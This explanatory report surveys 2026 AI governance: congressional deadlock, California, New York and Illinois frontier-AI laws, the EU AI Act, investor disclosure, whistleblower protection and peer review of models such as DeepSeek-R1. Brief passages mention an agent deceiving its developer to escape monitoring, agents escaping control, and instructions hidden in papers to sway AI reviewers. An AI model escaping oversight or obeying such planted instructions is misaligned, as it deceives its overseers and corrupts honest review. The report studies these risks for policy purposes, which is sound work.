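In *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, MacCleery (2026), a policy director at the civil rights group UnidosUS, argues that the collapse of limits on political money is an important and underappreciated reason why the United States has failed to govern AI. She sees this collapse as part of a decades-long weakening of the country's democratic institutions. She rejects the usual explanation that the technology is too complicated or moves too fast. Because both parties depend on the same wealthy donors, she writes, they consider only the policies those donors will tolerate. She cites a *New York Times* analysis which found that 300 billionaires and their immediate families gave 19% of all contributions in the 2024 federal elections.

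Her argument explains why weak proposals get a hearing more easily than strong ones. It does less to explain a deadlock in which AI companies disagree with one another. Anthropic and Leading the Future funded different approaches. In September 2026 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation", including independent assessments and incident reporting, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). A company can sincerely want a national law and still lobby for one it can easily comply with.

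### Why there is no comprehensive federal law

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a comprehensive law on AI safety. It has passed narrower ones, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, which addressed a harm that was easy to understand and that almost nobody in Congress wanted to defend. The act made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

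Rules for frontier developers raise harder disagreements, including one over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The White House tried again in March 2026 with a framework that, according to MacCleery, urged Congress to override state AI laws, create no new regulator and shield developers from liability. Senator Marsha Blackburn circulated a draft of nearly 300 pages that month, and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced his own federal framework in April. Both are Republicans, so the party had several competing proposals even before it negotiated with Democrats.

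Another disagreement is over who should check the companies. In September, the Senate Commerce Committee held bipartisan talks on a bill that OpenAI supported more strongly than its rivals did. Gold and Wu reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026) that Anthropic, some Democrats and AI safety groups feared the bill would let the industry police itself. In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a "partnership" with AI companies. People who agree that AI is dangerous still disagree on whether a regulator should be able to stop a release and whether states could impose stricter rules.

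Even without a law, the companies face government pressure. In mid-2026, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating with several agencies before releasing their most powerful models, under a scheme the administration called voluntary. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, complained that the process caused "far too much confusion". Such an arrangement makes oversight harder because a committee has no clear legal standard for judging either the company or the agency.

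### What changes on 3 January 2027

In November, with some votes still uncounted, Democrats were on track for at least 54 Senate seats and more than 250 House seats, according to Morrison Foerster. Robert Garcia, who is in line to chair the House Oversight Committee, issued a statement on election night that said only "Lawyer up." Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, said only "Subpoenas."

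*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects what lawmakers said they would investigate, and Nvidia is already high on the list. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and of Lutnick's Commerce Department. Warren wants to know which officials supported Huang's reinstatement, and Senator Ruben Gallego wants to know who traded shares before the announcement. Gregory Meeks, who is in line to chair the House Foreign Affairs Committee, is the senior Democrat on one of the committees that questioned Huang, so the inquiry should not have to start again.

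Morrison Foerster also expects hearings with AI executives and scrutiny of data centres' energy costs. Voters have given Democrats a reason to pursue both. In exit polls, 76% opposed a data centre in their community and 57% thought AI would do more harm than good. But promises made just after an election are easy to drop, and AI will compete for committees' time with the Iran war, immigration enforcement and alleged corruption.

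Hearings are more likely than laws because they need fewer votes. A committee chair can call a hearing without the president's agreement. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, six more than the 54 seats Democrats were on track to win. Trump responded to the election result with "VETO", and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 members in a full House. A comprehensive AI law would therefore need many Republican votes or Trump's consent. A law on export controls is more plausible because Republican chairmen are already asking for one.

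Even if Congress passes no law, the new committees' findings could cause legal trouble for AI companies. Morrison Foerster expects state attorneys general, who can sue companies and seek penalties, to use committee reports to guide their own investigations, and private plaintiffs may draw on the reports too. Democrats also won the attorney general's office in Texas, Georgia, Iowa and Kansas in November.

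## What must developers disclose by law, and what protects employees who speak out?

Frontier developers must now publish some safety information even without a subpoena or lawsuit. The European Union's requirements began in August 2025 and California's in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The state laws mostly require a company to write and follow its own safety plan. They do not set a minimum level of safety for models, and none lets a state block a model for being dangerous.

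| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety plans and audits from 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations |
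| What they publish | A safety plan and a report on each new model | Same as California | Same as California, plus a yearly outside audit | A summary of training data |
| What they send to officials | Serious incidents and summaries of risks from internal use | Same as California, plus major owners | Same as California, plus major owners | Serious incidents, and technical documents on request |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
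| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; a state financial regulator for filings | Attorney General; the emergency agency for filings | European Commission |

All three states require developers to report an incident to the authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

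### California's law

SB 53 replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, led to SB 53. An analysis by the California State Assembly described the new bill as "very light-touch" and said that late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

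California's SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Most duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, and only they face fines. A large developer must publish how it plans to assess and reduce catastrophic risks, use outside testers and protect its unreleased models from theft. When it releases a model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and state how far outsiders took part in them.

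The law requires a large developer to follow its own plan, so promises that used to be voluntary are now binding as long as they stay in the plan. The developer can weaken a promise if it publishes the revised plan and its reasons within 30 days of the change. It also has an incentive to word the plan vaguely. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its plan required. OpenAI replied that it had complied, because the plan required those safeguards only in narrower circumstances than the group claimed.

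SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally, which outsiders otherwise struggle to see. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from these models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public cannot read these summaries because the law exempts them, along with incident reports, from public records requests. From January 2027, the office must publish a yearly report on incidents, but it can include only anonymous, combined information.

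The definition of a reportable incident may matter more than the 15-day deadline. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If an agent broke into another company's computers but hurt no one and caused less damage than that, the incident would probably not qualify. It could still qualify if the agent had deceived its own developer to escape monitoring, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

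SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The law does not create an inspector to check whether the redactions were necessary, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

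### What New York and Illinois add

New York's law uses the same definitions as California's but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe an incident has happened. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

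The larger difference is that New York has a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules and require more reporting. Large developers will pay for the office and must file a statement telling it who owns them. A developer that doesn't file, or files false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The office could build up expertise and ask for more over time, whereas California's law relies on an emergency agency and a prosecutor with many other duties.

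New York's final RAISE Act omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections that appeared in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the loss of the audits to months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. He said Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass a similar law because many were "captive to special interests", according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor may have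 no financial interest in the developer, and the fee cannot depend on the result.

The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the company may require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may redact their copy too.

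The auditors check whether a company has followed the act and its own plan, not whether its models are safe, so a developer with a weak plan could pass every year. But they must also assess the company's internal controls and whether senior staff have real power to carry out the plan. Outsiders can rarely judge either from published documents.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that only the Attorney General can enforce the Illinois penalties. Neither New York nor Illinois lets private citizens sue over violations, so if an attorney general does not act, nobody else can take a developer to court under these laws.

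### Europe's stronger powers

The EU AI Act gives regulators more power than any of the state laws does. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must then test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. Most of this information goes to the European Commission's AI Office, so the public sees less of it.

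The act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets deadlines for the first report. Companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the act.

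Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw them. Fines are also much larger in Europe, where a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue could face one of about $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

No penalty under the four laws had become public by early December 2026. New York and Illinois could not yet impose one because their laws had not taken effect. The Commission had been able to issue fines for only four months and was reportedly preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. California's Attorney General has to bring a civil case to recover a penalty, so penalizing even a clear violation could take a long time.

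### The attempt to override state laws

Federal preemption of state laws could remove the American half of this system before most of it takes effect. The Senate rejected a freeze on state AI laws in July 2025. That December, President Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to override one.

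Congress has had several drafts to choose from. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

By September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). That month, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would override state laws but let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft would also legally require AI companies to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm, an obligation known as a duty of care.

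None of these proposals had become law by early December, so the state laws still stand. Whether preemption would weaken accountability depends on what replaces those laws. The Senate draft would let the federal government stop releases, a power no state has, so it could leave the public better off overall. If Congress froze the state laws without replacing them, the public would lose published plans, incident reports and Illinois's audits.

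California and New York officials can let a developer follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's own if the federal rule is at least as strict. In Illinois, the federal rule must also require independent audits. A company could then deal with one regulator while the states keep their minimum standards.

### What a listed company must tell investors

Securities law requires a company to file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public. The statement contains audited accounts and describes the main risks, important lawsuits and executive pay. Once listed, the company must report every quarter and announce certain major events, such as the departure of its chief executive, within four business days. Private companies do not have to make these disclosures to the public.

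Anthropic took on these duties when it went public in November 2026. In an amended filing shortly before the sale, it said it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated research in its safety policy. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Days earlier, METR, an outside evaluator, had published its own estimate of the speed-up. Including the statement in the filing increased Anthropic's legal risk if it was wrong, because investors can sue over material errors in a registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

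The main limit is that a fact must be "material". In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court said a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. Because the test is importance to investors, a danger that a model poses mostly to other people may not be material if it is unlikely to cost the company much in lawsuits, lost sales or regulation.

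Whether a fault in a model is material also depends on how much of the company's business relies on that model. A serious fault in Claude is likely to be material to Anthropic, which depends on it. A similar fault in Gemini might matter less to shareholders of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which also earns money from advertising and cloud computing.

A listed company can also stay silent about many material facts. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that pure silence does not violate the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, but a company breaks that rule if its silence makes something it has said misleading. It can usually keep trade secrets and the details of unreleased models private, and it has no general duty to publish its safety tests. It must promptly disclose material cyberattacks on its own systems, but this requirement might not apply if its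 AI agents attacked someone else's.

Companies that tell investors half-truths about their risks can face expensive lawsuits. In 2018 Alphabet discovered a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private data, but it told investors in its next quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. After the *Wall Street Journal* revealed the flaw, shareholders sued. An appeals court let the main claims proceed in 2021, partly because describing a risk as hypothetical can mislead investors if it has already happened. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. An AI company might face a similar claim if it warned that its agents "could" escape control when they already had.

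### Employees who want to warn the public

Employees often know about a danger before regulators or investors do, but their contracts can stop them from discussing it. A confidentiality clause covers the company's secrets, while a non-disparagement clause forbids criticism even if it reveals nothing secret. In 2024, journalists reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to accept a non-disparagement clause or risk losing equity they had already earned.

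In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI, and several signed anonymously. They asked companies not to enforce non-disparagement clauses against criticism about risks, to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and to protect current and former employees who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

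SB 53 met part of this demand. It bars a frontier developer from punishing a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report. The law also protects employees who report that the company has violated SB 53, for instance by ignoring its own safety plan. Developers cannot use contracts to take these rights away.

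The law makes retaliation cases easier for employees to win. An employee must show that speaking out probably contributed to a dismissal or other punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action anyway. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and the company may have to pay the legal fees of an employee who wins.

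Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. Directors and officers see the reports every quarter, except anyone accused in a report. This should make it harder for directors to say later that they weren't told about a problem.

Other states protect employees less consistently. The Illinois Senate passed a version of SB 315 that copied most of California's employee section, but not its rules on evidence, temporary relief and legal fees. The bill also amended the state's general Whistleblower Act to bar retaliation for good-faith reports of violations, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). New York's RAISE Act has no employee section, but the state's general labour law already protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That law covers former employees and many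 independent contractors as well as current staff, so it is broader than SB 53 in some ways.

A federal bill would extend similar protection across the country. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would cover employees, former employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, security flaws, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI. People who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and later go to court. They could win reinstatement and double back pay. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

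The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 already protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. An SEC rule also forbids any company, listed or not, from using a contract to stop people from reporting securities violations to the SEC. These laws therefore give clear protection to an Anthropic engineer who believes the company lied to investors about safety, but not to one who believes it honestly described a dangerous plan.

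The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous online channel for reports in November 2025. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors, job applicants, former staff and shareholders as well as employees. It can also protect someone who goes public, for example if officials fail to act on a report or there is an imminent danger to the public. An engineer in San Francisco could write to the AI Office, but would probably have to rely on American law if the company retaliated.

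### Dangers that break no law

SB 53's threshold for catastrophe leaves many dangers uncovered. If a safety engineer finds that a new model gives expert help with biological weapons, California protects the engineer's report even if releasing the model would be legal. But if a colleague finds that a chatbot encourages suicidal users to harm themselves, the deaths would happen one at a time and never meet the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or injuries in one incident. For the same protection, the colleague would need to show reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken some other law.

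To be a "covered employee" under SB 53, a person must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone in sales, or a programmer who comes across a failed safety test by chance, does not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects them if they report a violation, but not if they report a danger that is legal. According to the California State Assembly analysis, late amendments also dropped contractors from SB 53's protections. That excludes many freelance testers, and the staff of outside evaluators may see the same evidence as employees without having the same rights.

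SB 53 protects employees who report to the state Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not those who give the same evidence to a journalist or post it online. There are good reasons to send details of a weapons risk to officials first, but an employee has no protected way to go public if those officials do nothing.

Employees have more freedom to express an opinion than to release evidence. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The 2024 letter had mainly asked companies to let their employees speak. Signing *Pacing the Frontier* did not require anyone to reveal a secret, and California generally forbids employers from punishing employees for political activity. An employee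 who published internal test results to support the same argument could still be fired and sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

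## Does scientific peer review reach frontier AI models?

Peer review seldom reaches frontier models. Developers usually describe a new model in a report that they write and publish themselves, and American and European disclosure laws do not require them to send it to a journal. The best-known exception is R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which was described in a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature* in September 2025. As of early December 2026, no American developer appears to have put a flagship model through the same process.

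### What reviewers can check

Before a journal or conference publishes a paper, an editor sends it to a few independent experts, who are usually unpaid and often anonymous. They ask whether the methods suit the question, whether the results support the conclusions and whether the authors have missed a simpler explanation. The editor can refuse to publish until the authors give good answers. Reviewers therefore have some power over a company that wants the prestige of publication, but a company can avoid peer review entirely by not submitting its work.

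Reviewers read papers and seldom repeat the experiments. Training a frontier model can cost tens of millions of dollars or more, and developers rarely release what a reviewer would need to repeat it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) tracked 95 notable models from 2025, and the developers of 80 of them did not release the training code. A reviewer can spot a missing comparison or an exaggerated claim, but would struggle to detect invented results or alarming ones that the authors left out.

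### How much research skips review

Nobody seems to have counted how much of the frontier developers' work appears only in company reports, blog posts or preprints, which are papers researchers post publicly before or without peer review. Counts do exist for related areas. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) covers 50 papers on AI agents and their security, a small sample from a fast-moving subject. Of these, 37 were preprints, 3 were publications by AI labs and only 10 had passed peer review. Across all AI research, about 62,500 of roughly 258,000 publications in 2024 were in preprint repositories, according to Stanford HAI, though some of those will have reached a journal since.

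Unreviewed research also reaches regulators. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examined the research that companies, campaigners and others cited in public comments on AI rules. Preprints made up 41.9% of 4,451 citations to research articles. Of the 921 different preprints, 401 later passed peer review, and more may still pass because many were recent.

A preprint has no editor who can insist that its authors answer a critic before they publish. Preprints can still be excellent, and anyone who ignored them would miss much of the field. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a survey that covered only peer-reviewed papers, acknowledges that this choice left out a significant part of the work on AI safety.

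### DeepSeek-R1 in *Nature*

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and described it in a preprint. The main claim was that a model could learn to solve hard mathematics and coding problems largely by trial and error, without copying human-written solutions. In training, the model produced 16 answers to each question, a program checked them, and the training made the better answers more likely. *Nature* published a version of the preprint on 17 September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It reports that an early version of the model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on problems from a US mathematics competition.

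Eight experts reviewed the paper, and *Nature* published their reports alongside it. They objected to language that made the model sound human and asked for more technical detail, including the kinds of data DeepSeek had used. They were also concerned that R1's training data might have included the test questions, which would have inflated its scores. DeepSeek added results on newer tests.

The reviewers also pressed DeepSeek on safety. The preprint had said little about it and had not estimated how easily someone could turn R1 into a more dangerous model. In response, DeepSeek added a safety report with results from public and in-house tests, including tests in several languages and attempts to jailbreak the model. Guo and colleagues rated R1's own safety as "moderate", comparable to the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They rated it higher when DeepSeek's separate risk-control system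 was running, but people who download R1 can run it without that system.

The published paper also acknowledges that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, that its stronger reasoning would make such plans more workable, and that further training by users could weaken its protections. A company would not normally volunteer these statements in its advertising, so the review produced valuable information. But this information came eight months after the release, when millions of people had already downloaded R1.

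Reviewers could not establish whether DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek told them that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI, but conceded that its base model had learned from web pages, which would have included some AI-generated text. DeepSeek did not publish the full training data, so the reviewers could not check. One of them, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, said he could not be completely sure, but that other labs' attempts to reproduce the method suggested DeepSeek had not needed to copy.

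The paper's supplementary material also gave R1's training cost for the first time. It was $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the underlying model.

In Science News's *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, another reviewer, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, said that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", which lets others verify and improve its methods. He did not think the review had established how R1 solves problems. A good score cannot show whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or remembered it, and the "thoughts" that R1 writes out may not match what happens inside it. The R1 paper has also drawn a published critique of its methods, ethical governance and scientific claims. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* gives the critic's reasons for writing it.

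*Bring us your LLMs* (2025), an editorial in *Nature*, urged other companies to submit their models for peer review. It argued that developers who choose their own tests are grading their own work, and that independent reviewers can make them support their claims with evidence. Review would not require a company to reveal its secrets. In 2023, for example, Google published a paper in *Nature* on Med-PaLM, a specialised medical model whose weights it kept private.

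American developers do not seem to have accepted the invitation to submit their flagship models for peer review. They publish long safety reports, and some let outside groups such as METR review those reports, but no journal editor decides whether the developers' answers to reviewers are good enough.

### What companies choose not to publish

Companies build nearly all leading models but publish a small share of the research. Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and academia produced one, according to Stanford HAI. Industry accounted for only 11.5% of AI publications in 2024 and 6 of that year's 100 most-cited papers, down from 19 in 2022.

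The papers that companies do publish have a large influence. *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026) compared five frontier companies with six leading American universities. A 2025 preprint of the same study reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each drew far more citations for work on safety and reliability than any of the universities. If these companies avoid a subject, academics lose some of the research they rely on most.

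In April 2025, the *Financial Times*, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The company could delay some papers for six months and required several approvals, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), an account of the story. Sherwood News reported in *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* that some researchers said DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's Gemini models performing worse than rivals, or that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. One called being unable to publish a "career killer", according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. DeepMind acknowledged the policy change but said it still shared a great deal of research.

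Google's priorities have since moved further towards products. In July 2026 the *Financial Times* found that most of the researchers who wrote the papers on AlphaFold, DeepMind's Nobel-winning system for predicting protein shapes, had moved to other work within the past year, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*.

OpenAI has faced a similar complaint about research that could embarrass it. In December 2025, *WIRED* cited four people who said the company had become reluctant to publish findings on AI's economic harms, such as lost jobs. At least two members of its economic research team had left, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote to colleagues that the team was in effect becoming the company's advocacy arm. The team's head reported to Chris Lehane, who runs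 OpenAI's global affairs.

OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that a company that releases AI should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects.

OpenAI had faced earlier disputes over publishing research. Miles Brundage, who led policy research there, said when he left in October 2024 that the company's limits on publishing had become too much. Fortune (2024) also reported that Altman had rebuked a board member, Helen Toner, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company.

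Both news stories rely heavily on unnamed sources, and outsiders cannot read the unpublished papers to check who is right. Delaying publication can also be responsible if a paper describes an unfixed security flaw. But selective publication would undermine peer review even if every published paper were accurate. If a company runs ten studies and submits only the three with flattering results, reviewers can approve all three and readers will still be misled.

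### Reviewers under strain

AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, where thousands of reviewers work to a fixed deadline. NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, received 21,575 submissions to its main track in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2020. Its acceptances grew from 1,898 to 5,286 over the same period, according to *Whose Safety?* (2026). Acceptances at ICLR, another leading conference, rose from 687 to 3,703. Organisers have had to recruit many more reviewers, including inexperienced ones.

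Many reviewers now use AI to cope. In *ChatGPT is transforming peer review* (2024), the Stanford researcher James Zou wrote that AI was producing up to 17% of reviews at major computer-science venues. Pangram, which sells AI-detection software, later estimated that 21% of the reviews for ICLR's 2026 conference were entirely AI-generated. The two figures come from different methods, so they do not measure a trend precisely. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) cites a *Nature* report that more than half of researchers use AI for peer review, often against guidance, though that use can include minor help with wording.

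AI assistance can make reviews better. In a randomised trial at ICLR in 2025, an AI system commented privately on reviewers' drafts, and 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews. AI is riskier when it replaces the reviewer's judgement. Some authors have hidden instructions in their papers telling AI reviewers to be positive. A reviewer assessing work on a frontier model might also be relying on a product of the company under review or of a competitor.

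In October 2025, after a surge of AI-generated submissions, arXiv, the main preprint server for AI research, stopped accepting computer-science review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) warns that this could backfire if AI reviewers tend to reject papers that disagree with them, because unreviewed papers would keep that dissent on record. The warning rests on a mathematical model, and arXiv still accepts ordinary research papers without peer review.

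Reviewers may also have ties to the industry whose work they judge. Large technology companies funded about 10% of papers at top AI conferences between 2018 and 2022, according to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025). The share fell slightly after 2020, and funding from public and non-profit bodies was more common. Editors may struggle to find qualified, independent reviewers because many experts have worked for the same few companies, though funding does not show that a reviewer is biased.

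### What a favourable review would prove

A favourable review of a safety paper would show that independent experts thought its evidence supported its claims. Those claims would apply to one version of a model, tested in particular ways on particular dates. For example, the R1 paper states that R1 could not use tools such as search engines, so its safety results reveal little about how an agent with internet access would behave.

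The model may also be out of date before the review is finished. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, and by the time the *Nature* paper appeared in September, the company's service had moved to the newer V3.1. Researchers can still download the original R1 and repeat the tests. A company that put a closed model through the same process could withdraw the reviewed version, and outsiders could no longer test it.

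Academic studies of AI similarly tend to test models that are behind the best available. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, and compared the models in each paper with the best one publicly available when the researchers ran their tests. The typical paper was behind by more than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart, and that lag was growing.

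Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the test dates, because only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full gave one. In the papers that did, the gap was about a third as large. They also estimate that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general, which readers could easily mistake for findings about current models. An old result can still be correct, but a reassuring one may not apply to a model with new abilities.

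*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) suggests using both preprints and journal review. Researchers would release a dated preprint with their code and data, which others could check while the model was still in use. Journals would then review the claims that should last longer. For frontier developers, this would mean publishing test results with each release and sending the testing methods to a journal. A company will soon replace the model it tested, but it can reuse a sound method for detecting dangerous behaviour to test the next one.

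## How much can outside evaluators and academics see?

Most researchers see no more of a frontier model than a paying customer does. Government institutes and a few private groups test models with special access, sometimes before release. Fewer still read a developer's internal documents. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let small teams of outsiders work inside their companies. Evaluators with more access can see more, but the company also has more say over who takes part and what they can publish.

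### Research with a customer's account

Anyone with an account can question a model thousands of times and record the answers to compare models, measure bias or find harmful advice. These tests don't reveal how the company trained the model or whether its staff already knew about the faults they uncover. Researchers can learn more from open-weight models, because they can inspect the models' internals and retrain them. But the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed models in December 2026, and their developers usually keep the training data private.

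Abraham and Bucknall found that many companies' terms of service discourage independent testing. Safety researchers also risk having their accounts suspended. To check whether a chatbot will help build a bomb, they have to ask it the same questions as someone who wants to build one, so the company may treat their research as misuse.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue researchers who test their models in good faith and responsibly report what they find. They also asked them to promise not to suspend these researchers' accounts, and suggested that an independent body could help decide who qualifies. Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support. Software companies already make similar promises to people who look for security flaws.

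A company's promise cannot change the law, and lawmakers have done little so far. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for AI research from the federal ban on breaking digital locks. It concluded that researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms, not from the ban. California's expert report on frontier AI recommended a safe harbour in 2025, but the law that followed, SB 53, protects only some employees, not outside researchers.

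### A flaw in a popular ranking

Outsiders can still find serious faults without inside access. Chatbot Arena, a public ranking run by LMArena, shows people answers from two unnamed models and asks them to vote for the better one. AI companies advertise their scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests and found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. It counted 27 versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

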